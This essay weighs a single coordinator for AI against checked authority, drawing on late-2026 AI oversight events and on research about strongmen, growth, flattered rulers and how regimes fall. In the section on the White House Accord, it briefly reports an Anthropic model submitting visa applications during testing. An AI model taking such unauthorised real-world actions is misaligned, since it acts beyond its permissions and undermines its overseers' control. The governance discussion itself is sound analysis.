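The argument depends on how fast and how far AI progresses, whether one project can keep the gains to itself, and who could restrain that project. Forethought does not claim to know how AI will progress, but thinks it is possible for one project to gain a runaway lead. A government can take over a company by force, but only other countries could restrain a national project, by threatening war or withholding the equipment needed to make advanced chips. A project run by a group of countries would be even harder to restrain, because the group would have more military power and might own the whole chip supply chain.

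Forethought still prefers a group of countries, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. It would limit membership to democracies, partly because it doubts that the United States would ever hand control to a global body. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries did not get too many. Votes would not follow population, because a country could then gain power after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, to make them less likely to steal the model or attack the data centres. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as it was for the international satellite organisation Intelsat when it began.

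Forethought holds these views weakly and says only that the risk of a world government makes such features more desirable than they would otherwise be. The time limit looks least secure, because a board that could disarm every army could also ignore its own expiry date. This is the coordinator's problem on a much larger scale. The limit might hold if the members physically controlled different parts of the project, such as data centres in several countries, so that none could run it alone.

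### The White House Accord

Two events in late 2026 help show which tasks need speed, secrecy or a single decider. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text requires "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The reviews he set up in June had none either. They gave security agencies early access to powerful models if a company agreed, but no authority to block a launch (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026).

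The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. By the end of December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

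None of this had to happen within hours, and very little had to be secret. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 45 days, so in principle it could have written auditing rules before the executive had agreed on a timetable. Congress might well have failed to agree on anything, but slow legislatures cannot explain why the executive took two months to agree on these dates.

Having one president did not leave AI decisions to one person either, since four officials lead the task force that oversees the Accord. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force formally began work on 15 October, it gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI and discussed no new laws or rules.

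A supporter of central command could reply that the Accord moved slowly because nobody had the power to give orders, and that an official with that power could have required auditors in October. This is a fair point and the best argument for more central authority that the Accord provides. But the missing power was the legal power to compel companies. Congress could give that to an agency while keeping the agency's decisions subject to court review and its head subject to other checks.

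Incident reports are more urgent. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of those leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for early warnings about hacks and other failures. A company whose model is misbehaving needs to know whom to contact, and having a single contact helps, but that official doesn't need the power to run the country.

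### The weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a better test, because they involved real secrets and a serious danger. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

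All this supports the claims about secrecy and involving few people, but only for a while. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding such weaknesses. Secrecy is useful only if defenders use the time it gives them to replace the vulnerable systems.

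That work takes months or years. The move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers has been under way since about 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. A huge number of organisations have to update their own software, and an order from the top cannot replace that work. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the measure of readiness is agility, or how easily an organisation can replace one algorithm with another. Organisations have to build that in before a crisis.

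The public announcements went badly, and one person in charge might have handled them better. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing messages. On Monday, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards, which outside experts considered impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, called for upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight technology companies backed it. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. By Saturday, a US official was telling people they did not need to hoard food. Two companies and the government then issued coordinated statements.

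Someone with authority over the announcements could probably have prevented much of this. That authority is small compared with the coordinator's, but it deserves its own check. Banks and hospitals around the world depend on cryptography, and two American companies and one government decided what their customers would learn and when. The joint statement does not mention Congress. A few legislators with security clearance could have received the full findings with little added risk of a leak.

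Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps to run its working group on the Accord. When the findings became public, he issued a statement reminding the companies of their commitments under the Accord. Giving one official all these roles makes sense because the issues overlap. But power can become concentrated through a series of reasonable steps like these, and deciding who will check such an official is easier before the next emergency than during it.

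The table compares the main tasks in the two events.

| Task | How soon? | Secret? | Did it need one decider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an AI incident | Within hours | Often, at first | No, but one place to report it |
| Protecting the attack methods | At once | Yes | No, each company restricted its own |
| Warning the public | Within days | In part | It would have helped |
| Replacing weak cryptography | Months or years | No | No |
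| Making AI companies accept audits | Within months | Mostly not | No, but someone must be able to compel them |

Both events were easier than the payments crisis in one respect, because nobody was using the weaknesses to attack banks. If a criminal had found them first, somebody would have had to choose within hours which networks to shut down, with no time to persuade every owner. The need to make that decision is the strongest case for a coordinator, whose work might take a weekend.

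## What strongmen delivered, and why their decisions got worse

A coordinator who got payments working over a weekend would have done the country a service, but if he were still in charge fifteen years later, he would be its ruler. People who like the idea of such a ruler usually expect him to make them richer, and economists have tested that expectation in several ways. They mostly look at growth in income per person because most countries have recorded it for decades, although it leaves out a great deal, including how many people the ruler imprisoned.

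### What happened to growth when leaders died

Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because growth also affects who leads. Leaders tend to lose office in recessions, and coups are less likely during booms. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each of the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 for which they had enough data.

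Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders in six, raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats the figure is 2.1 points. They detected no effect when the leader of a democracy died, or when the autocrat who died had ruled in a system with political parties. The effect was largest for rulers with no party or legislature to restrain them.

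In some countries, economic growth rose sharply after the leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

On average, though, growth hardly changed when an autocrat died, because some countries had lost a good ruler and others a terrible one. Unrestrained power seems to widen the range of results without clearly improving the average. Suppose a country would grow by 2% a year under an average ruler. After twenty years its people would be 49% richer. Under a ruler who added 2.1 percentage points to annual growth, their incomes would more than double, and under one who subtracted 2.1 points they would end up slightly poorer. A country gets only one of those two results, even though their average is better than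 49% because growth compounds.

The gamble is less risky if a country can remove its ruler. If the same country replaced its bad ruler with an average one after four years, its people would be 37% richer at the end instead of 2% poorer. To do that, they would have to recognize within those four years that he was bad.

### Telling skill from luck

That is harder than it sounds. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accept that leaders affect growth and try to work out how much each leader since 1950 contributed. They adapted a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers from their pupils' test scores. A class may do well because of the teacher or because it was a good year, and the same goes for an economy. The method therefore credits a leader with only part of any unusual growth during his time in office. Leaving out their correction for how fast the country usually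 grows, the part is

leader variance ÷ (leader variance + yearly noise variance ÷ years in office)

In the simulations, leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5. A leader who serves six years gets credit for about 35% of the unusual growth, so if the economy grew three points faster than normal during those years, the best guess is that he added about one point. A leader who serves thirty years gets credit for about 73%, because good and bad luck have had more time to cancel out.

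Using the full method, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish only 44 of 646 leaders from an average one. Growth during a leader's term was such a poor guide that they would have made smaller errors by treating every leader as average. Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after Mao, is not among the 44, because China's growth was very volatile and was also high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method gives too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed his country permanently. In the version published in 2025, they measure uncertainty differently but still find that few leaders stand out.

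This is a problem for Hamilton's argument as well as for admirers of strongmen. Like the voters in Ferejohn's model, real voters often know who was in charge but cannot tell a bad leader from an unlucky one. They have to judge leaders partly on other things, such as whether they stole or lied, and a free press helps a lot in finding that out.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked across 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 for autocrats under whom growth was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. If autocrats had no effect, 2.5% of them should look good and another 2.5% should look bad by chance. The study found that 3.3% looked good, which is close enough to be chance, but 6.8% looked bad, which is more than chance would explain.

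Comparing every ruler with a world average is a little unfair to autocrats whose countries were already growing slowly, so Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after each ruler took office. Growth fell after the bad ones took office. It did not change after the apparently good ones did, so they may have inherited a boom.

### Democracies, populists and false figures

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has an income per person about 20% higher than it would otherwise have had, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The study followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Its estimate allows for the fact that countries often become democratic just after an economic slump, when incomes might have recovered anyway.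 Poor countries gained as much as rich ones. The gains seem to have come from more investment, better schooling and health care, and less unrest.

Other economists dispute the size of the effect. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same data but let the effect differ between countries, and found an average of about 10%. In his analysis, dropping as little as 3% of the observations also made some of the original estimates statistically insignificant. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, in *Mastering Panel Metrics*, corrected a statistical bias in the original analysis and found a substantially larger effect. Much of the earlier research had found that democracy did not help growth or even slightly reduced it. The recent work makes it hard to argue that democracy holds growth back, but it compares democracies with autocracies of every kind, including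 those run by a party or a group of military officers.

Elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power are closer to what the minister's critics fear. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) covers many such leaders. It identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020, defined as leaders who claim to be the only true representative of the people against a corrupt elite. It compares each leader's country with a weighted group of real countries whose economies had moved in much the same way before the populist took office. After fifteen years, income per person was 10% lower in the populists' countries than in the comparison groups.

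Many populists take office just after a recession or financial crisis, which could explain some of the damage. But the result held when Funke and colleagues also matched countries on their history of crises. They warn against confusing populists with autocrats, since only a few populists became full dictators. Still, judicial independence and press freedom typically declined under populists, who stayed in office for eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders.

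All these comparisons probably overstate growth under autocrats, because autocrats exaggerate their figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) checked official figures against satellite measurements of night-time light, which a statistics office cannot easily fake. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. An earlier study using night-time lights, Magee and Doces's *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, put the exaggeration at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

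Some of these figures are meant for foreigners and the public, but a ruler who punishes bad news may end up believing false statistics himself. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's work, the Soviet regime executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census after it produced unsatisfactory results. The executions gave later officials a strong reason to report the numbers the regime wanted.

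### Singapore and South Korea

The best evidence for strong leaders comes from two Asian countries that were poor in 1960 and are now rich. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person grew by about 6.3% a year during the thirty years of his rule that Easterly and Pennings cover, fast enough to double every eleven years. They credit Lee with 2.1 percentage points of that growth, after allowing for rapid growth in the rest of Asia and under Singapore's other leaders. Park Chung-hee, an army officer, seized power in South Korea in 1961 and ruled until 1979. Growth there averaged 6.4% a year, and they estimate that he contributed 1.8 points. Both men are among the few leaders whose effect can be clearly distinguished from luck, and false statistics cannot explain their countries' present wealth.

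Lee welcomed foreign manufacturers when many former colonies distrusted them, built public housing on a huge scale and let investigators pursue his own ministers for corruption. Park's government controlled the banks and gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets. Both men planned further ahead than most elected governments do, and their admirers say that is what a strong leader is for. Both also treated opponents harshly. Lee's government held one former member of Singapore's parliament without trial for 23 years. Park's security services tortured dissidents, and in 1972 he dissolved the National Assembly and introduced a constitution that let him stay in office indefinitely.

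Singapore and South Korea show that personal authority and excellent government can go together, but not that a country which chooses a strongman should expect a Lee or a Park. In a group of 600 autocrats, luck alone would make about fifteen look unusually good for growth, and people would write admiring books about some of them. Reasoning from Lee and Park alone ignores the role of luck and leaves out the failures, which attract less study. Few people outside Haiti remember Raoul Cédras, who has the worst contribution to growth in Easterly and Pennings's list. He was a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991 and brought on sanctions that wrecked the economy.

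Lists of successful leaders also include many who had to win elections. The highest estimate, 3.25 points, is for Seretse Khama of Botswana. Easterly and Pennings do not count Botswana as an established democracy, but Khama won contested elections throughout his presidency. The second highest is for Hayato Ikeda, an elected prime minister of Japan.

Lee and Park also faced more outside checks than it might seem. Foreign companies could leave Singapore if Lee governed badly. Korean exporters had to satisfy customers abroad, who had no reason to flatter Park, so he could compare what his officials told him with what foreigners bought. Both men also had dangerous neighbours and could have lost their countries if their economies had been weak. Some economists think pressure from inside the regime works in a similar way. In a model by Besley and Kudamatsu that Rizio and Skali describe, an autocracy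 grows well when the group that put the ruler in power can replace him without losing power itself. If that is right, the most successful autocracies did well partly because insiders could replace the ruler.

### What people stop telling a ruler

Growth figures give only mixed support to the idea that rulers get worse the longer they stay. If this were generally true, growth should have improved most after the deaths of the longest-serving rulers, but Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after his death. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2015) did find that longer stays by dictators were associated with slower growth. Time alone probably doesn't make rulers worse. A better explanation from political economists is that a ruler's power to punish gradually cuts him off from the truth, increasingly so as he removes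 the people who could safely contradict him.

The Canadian economist Ronald Wintrobe called the basic problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). When a ruler can ruin anyone who criticises him, sensible people stop criticising him, including those who wish him well. A prime minister in a democracy can learn from newspapers that a policy is unpopular, but this ruler hears praise whether people admire him or hate him, so he can't judge what they think. He knows this, which makes him suspicious, and he may respond with more repression. That frightens people further, and he learns even less.

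Wintrobe thought dictators rule by buying loyalty as well as by fear. They pay key supporters more than they could earn under anyone else. This gives those supporters a reason to want the ruler to survive, but not to tell him that his favourite project is failing, especially if they make money from it.

Timur Kuran, a Turkish-American economist, studied the same silence from the perspective of those who keep it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. The term covers a guest who praises a sofa he finds ugly as well as a citizen who lies out of fear of the police. But under a strongman, the pressure is heavy and nearly everybody feels it at once.

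An example adapted from Kuran's work shows how this can mislead a ruler. Ten officials in a ministry all know that a policy is failing. One will say so regardless of what the others do. The other nine will speak only after at least 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 people have spoken. The first official speaks, nobody joins him, and the ruler concludes that nine of the ten support the policy. Now suppose that one of the two officials who needed two people to go first needs only one. He joins the first critic, which is enough to bring in the third official, then the fourth, and soon nine of the ten are complaining. The officials' opinions are almost the same in both cases, so a ruler who hears one critic cannot tell how close he is to hearing nine. This matters for how regimes fall, but it also damages ordinary policy-making, because an official's silence about a bad plan looks just like agreement.

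How much people hide their political views varies by country. Researchers can estimate this with a list experiment. Some people see a list of harmless statements, others see the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye et al., 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 and found support for President Putin within about ten percentage points of ordinary polls, so most of his popularity then was real. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found a much larger gap in China, where more than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in the list experiments.

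### Loyal advisers and able ones

A ruler who knows that people flatter him takes a risk if he hires brilliant advisers and orders them to be honest. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). An able adviser is better at discovering plots, but he is also better at judging whether a plot would succeed, and therefore whether to join it. A less able adviser is safer to keep because he is less likely to pick the winning side.

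The following numbers are invented and much simpler than Egorov and Sonin's model. An able adviser spots 90% of plots but betrays the ruler 30% of the time. A loyal one spots only 60% but betrays him 5% of the time. The ruler falls if his adviser betrays him or misses a plot, so his chance of survival is

(1 − chance of betrayal) × (1 − chance of a plot × chance of missing it)

| | Able adviser | Loyal adviser |
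|---|---|---|
| Spots a plot | 90% | 60% |
| Betrays the ruler | 30% | 5% |
| Ruler survives if a plot is certain | 63% | 57% |
| Ruler survives if the chance of a plot is 20% | 69% | 87% |

The ruler does slightly better with the able adviser if a plot is certain, but much better with the loyal one if the chance of a plot is only 20%. He should prefer ability only if the chance is above about 81%. Few rulers constantly face that much danger, so he picks loyalty, which is the right choice from his own point of view.

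Choosing the loyal adviser over the able one harms the country. If the skills used to detect plots also help detect bad policies, the able adviser would miss 10% of the serious mistakes in the ruler's plans, while the loyal one would miss 40%. The ruler accepts the additional mistakes because a policy failure, such as a failed irrigation scheme, is unlikely to get him killed.

Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to choose mediocre advisers. The table suggests instead that rulers in great danger will turn to able people, because it keeps the chance of betrayal fixed. In practice, an able adviser is more tempted to change sides when the ruler looks weak. If a plot were certain and this raised his chance of betrayal from 30% to 40%, the ruler would survive only 54% of the time with him and would still be better off with the loyal adviser.

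This danger is real. Park Chung-hee's own intelligence chief shot him dead at a dinner in 1979. Lee Kuan Yew kept very able ministers for decades, among them Goh Keng Swee, who planned much of Singapore's economic policy. But Lee led a disciplined party that could win elections, and ministers who fell out with him usually risked their careers rather than their lives. The less people have to lose in a change of leader, the easier it is for a leader to work with possible successors. A coordinator whom parliament can dismiss would resent being replaced by a clever deputy, but he would be safe afterwards, so he can take the risk of appointing one.

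### False grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged family farms into huge communes, and farmers left the fields to build dams and make steel in backyard furnaces. Mao expected enormous harvests. Local officials competed to report them, since modest figures suggested a lack of faith and large ones could bring promotion. Each level of government added up the claims from below and often inflated them again. The leadership announced a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was probably about 200 million.

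The state based its share of the grain on such claims. In 1959 the harvest fell by about 15%, but officials collected more grain than the year before, and China kept exporting it. Villages that had reported false surpluses could not correct them without admitting they had lied. Some officials assumed peasants were hiding grain and searched their homes for it.

Mao had a chance to correct the policy in July 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the Leap's failures. Peng was a revolutionary veteran and his criticisms were fairly polite. Mao had the letter copied and handed round, accused Peng of leading an anti-party clique and dismissed him. A campaign against officials with similar doubts followed, and the Leap continued for more than a year. Officials who might have sent Mao accurate figures had now seen a marshal dismissed for criticising the policy.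 *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million to 45 million deaths in the countryside.

Ambition seems to have mattered as well as fear. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who could still hope for promotion to full membership. The alternates took about 3% more of the harvest beyond what would have been normal, and more people died in their provinces.

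False reports only partly explain the famine. Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, the reverse of what one would expect. The government took a larger share from productive areas and had fixed its demands in advance, so it could not adjust when their harvests failed. Such a rigid plan could have killed many people even if every official had been honest. But honest officials could have told Beijing that the plan was failing, and Peng's dismissal left few willing to do so.

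The Indian economist Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and governments fear losing elections. But he and Jean Drèze also calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that, because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as died in China's entire famine. Elections seem to be much better at preventing disasters that make headlines than slow ones. China under Mao did better than India at basic health care but made a catastrophic mistake that India avoided. Jones and Olken's figures would lead one to expect this wide range of results.

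### What Saddam Hussein did not know in 2003

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US military researchers interviewed captured Iraqi officials and read thousands of the regime's documents. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006) summarised the results. Saddam Hussein had not expected the Americans to march on Baghdad. He believed France and Russia would use their influence to prevent an invasion, and that the United States would not accept the casualties. He still thought he would survive even when foreign troops were in the country.

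His officials had good reasons not to correct him. In 1982, during a disastrous war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for frank advice. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that Saddam step down for a while to make peace easier, and Saddam had him killed. Twenty years later, people who ran weapons programmes reported progress they had not made, and generals said units were ready when they were not.

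Saddam had also organized his army to protect himself from a coup. He gave important commands to relatives and others he trusted, restricted contact between senior officers and kept most of the regular forces out of the capital. He was reluctant to let the army blow up bridges in the south because he might need them to send troops against a rebellion. When his son Qusay presented a new plan for defending Baghdad in December 2002, a senior Republican Guard general objected that it would not work, but learned that Saddam had already approved it.

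Much of this made sense because Saddam most feared being overthrown by his own people. A rebellion had spread across most of Iraq's provinces in 1991, and he had survived several plots. He chose loyal officers over able ones for the reason in the table. His precautions against his own people worked, but they left him with an army that could do little against a foreign one. He was also vague about chemical and biological weapons, which he no longer had, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have them. This vagueness helped convince Washington that he did.

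Free discussion in a democracy makes leaders more likely to hear the truth, but it cannot make them act on it. The United States had a free press, an opposition and several competing intelligence agencies, yet it went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. In 2005 an official commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about those weapons. The commission could publish that finding and its members could go on with their careers, so the agencies had a chance to learn from their mistake. But voters had re-elected the president a few months earlier.

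### Personal rule and war

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has studied whether personalist regimes fight more wars than others. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), her article on conflicts between states in the second half of the twentieth century, sorts autocracies by whether other members of the regime could punish the leader and whether those members were mostly civilians or soldiers.

Autocracies in which powerful civilians could restrain the leader, such as the post-Stalin Soviet Union, were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. Personalist regimes were more likely to start them, whether the ruler was a soldier or a civilian. So were military juntas, even though a junta's officers can remove its leader. Weeks argues that officers tend to see force as a normal and effective tool, so a leader who answers only to them faces little pressure to avoid it.

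Weeks argues that personalist rulers are more warlike partly because of how they gain power. Men who win power through violence have learned that it works, and many have ambitions beyond retiring safely. Once in office, they rely on advisers who owe them their positions and are unlikely to warn them that a war would go badly. They also have less to fear from defeat. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks found that personalist rulers did worse than other leaders in the wars they started, but were less likely to lose office after a defeat.

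Part of the link between personal rule and war could have other causes, since a dangerous region might produce both. Weeks allowed for factors such as a country's military strength and its distance from its rivals, but no one can assign dictators to countries at random. Still, her findings fit the rest of the evidence well. Growth and peace both seem to suffer most under rulers whom nobody inside the regime can restrain.

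Saddam is one of her main cases. He invaded Iran in 1980, expecting a quick victory over a country in the middle of a revolution, and fought for eight years without gaining anything. Two years after that war ended, he invaded Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States drove his army out. A prime minister would probably have lost office by 1982, but Saddam was still president in 2003 and still choosing his own advisers.

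## How strongman regimes ended

Saddam Hussein made ruinous mistakes for more than twenty years, but it took a foreign army to remove him. People who distrust strongmen often claim that such rulers eventually bring themselves down. To test that claim, researchers must first define what counts as the end of a strongman's rule.

When a dictator loses power, one of three things happens. After gunmen killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, another member of his inner circle, Hosni Mubarak, took over and little changed. After the Shah of Iran fled in 1979, clerics built a different dictatorship. After Tunisia's Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled in 2011, the country moved to democracy. Of these three cases, Geddes and colleagues count only Iran and Tunisia as regime endings. They define a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences their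 decisions. Soldiers or former soldiers ran Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but their data set divides those years among three regimes because a different group took control in 1969 and again in 1971.

The data give each regime one label, such as personalist or party-based, for its whole life, so they do not show when a ruler gathered power. The personalist label also leaves out some rulers whom many people would call strongmen. Mubarak's Egypt and Ben Ali's Tunisia were narrowly classed as party-based because their ruling parties still had some influence.

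### How long they lasted and how they fell

Geddes (1999) found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes about 15 and single-party regimes almost 23. She left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military, so the true average for military regimes is lower. In the newer data, the median military or personalist regime lasted eight years. A few regimes that survive for decades can raise the average well above the median. By either measure, strongman regimes tend to end sooner than party regimes, but there is no sign that they collapse faster than juntas.

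They differ more clearly in how they end. The table combines both sets of figures.

| | Military | Personalist | Dominant-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of the regime | 9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| Regimes that ended by force | Under half | Over 80% | Over 60% |
| Leaders exiled, jailed or killed after losing office | Between the other two | 69% | 37% |
| Leader escapes these fates if a new autocracy follows | 37% | 16% | 36% |
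| Leader escapes them if democracy follows | 63% | 36% | 80% |

Fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force (through a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion) gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. A party boss who negotiates a move to democracy will probably keep his freedom, but a personalist ruler will probably lose his even if a democracy replaces him, because he has usually left no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity. This gives him good reason to fight on, which makes a violent end more likely.

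Since the Cold War, about half of the personalist regimes that collapsed have given way to democracy, compared with two-thirds of dominant-party regimes. The personalist share is higher than in earlier decades, but it excludes cases in which the ruler left but the regime survived.

### Insiders, crowds and old age

Svolik collected every case between 1946 and 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost office by unconstitutional means, and could establish how it happened for 303 of them. These exclude rulers who died naturally or left through an election or a vote of the ruling body. Insiders removed 205 of the 303, or more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his count of coups is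 broader than Powell and Thyne's.

Rulers who last for decades lose power differently from other rulers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers leaders after the Cold War who had held power for at least twenty years. Among the personalist ones, 40% died in office, 20% fell to protests, 13% lost power in civil wars, and even fewer fell to coups. These percentages appear to come from only about fifteen leaders, so a single case could move them by almost seven points. But they fit Svolik's argument that a ruler's allies are most dangerous to him early on, before he becomes too powerful for them to remove. Soviet insiders removed Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after about nine, while Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, who lasted longest, died in office.

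*Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) reports that mass uprisings have become the most common way for a dictatorship to fall, although they occur in fewer than 4% of the years that countries spend under autocracy. Nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign.

The death of a dictator in office seldom brings democracy. In an earlier article, *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of those cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. The gap is partly due to how long these rulers had been in power. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, the two researchers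 wrote in Good Authority, so most had regimes that were already good at surviving. Many of the other exits were also attempts to destroy the regime.

The 87% average includes rulers with strong parties behind them. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) warns that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. When a long-serving ruler of any kind left office after the Cold War, by death or otherwise, democracy followed within a year in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the ruler had served less than twenty years. Repression tended to ease afterwards, even where the regime survived.

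### Why supporters stop supporting

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of why a ruler's supporters stay or leave. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs. If the coalition is small, he can buy its members' loyalty with money and privileges instead of governing well for everyone. If it is also small compared with the selectorate, each member knows that he is easy to replace. A general who helps a challenger take power may be left out of the new coalition, which gives him a reason to stay loyal to the current ruler.

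A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. The ruler pays a general r a year. A challenger offers him a single bribe, b, to change sides, after which the general's chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. The general values each year's income at δ times the income of the year before. If both the ruler and the challenger could expect to stay in power indefinitely, he would remain loyal as long as

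b ≤ r × (1 − δ × W/S) ÷ (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the challenger must offer more than 5.5 years' pay when the coalition is half of the selectorate, and more than 9.9 years' pay when it is 1%. The ruler with the smaller coalition is therefore safer.

But suppose the general comes to believe that the ruler has only an even chance of surviving each year, and that he himself will get nothing if the ruler falls. The bribe needed drops from 9.9 years' pay to about 1.7, even though his pay hasn't changed. Each supporter who leaves also makes the ruler look weaker to the rest. A coalition that has seemed solid for twenty years can therefore collapse in a week.

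Geddes and colleagues accept that a ruler depends on such a group but think its interests matter more than its size. Geddes argues that officers mostly care about keeping the army united and can return to barracks with their careers and pay intact. In a game she uses to illustrate this, most officers get 4 points for being in power together and 5 for being in barracks together. The two factions of a ruling party get 10 and 8 points while they share office and none if both lose it. A strongman's friends and relatives have even more to lose, since they may face poverty, prison or murder. This helps to explain why juntas often negotiate an exit from power and personal regimes seldom do.

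Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at what happened inside long-lived regimes before their rulers died or were driven out. Where the ruler died in office, the elite had generally agreed on using force. Uzbekistan's security services obeyed Islam Karimov when he ordered them to crush a protest in the city of Andijan in 2005, and he ruled until he died in 2016. Senior people had often already left the ruler in cases where protests drove him out. In Burkina Faso, a former stalwart of Blaise Compaoré's ruling party set up an opposition party in 2010, and soldiers mutinied in 2011. Compaoré resigned amid mass protests in 2014.

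### Armies that cannot overthrow the ruler

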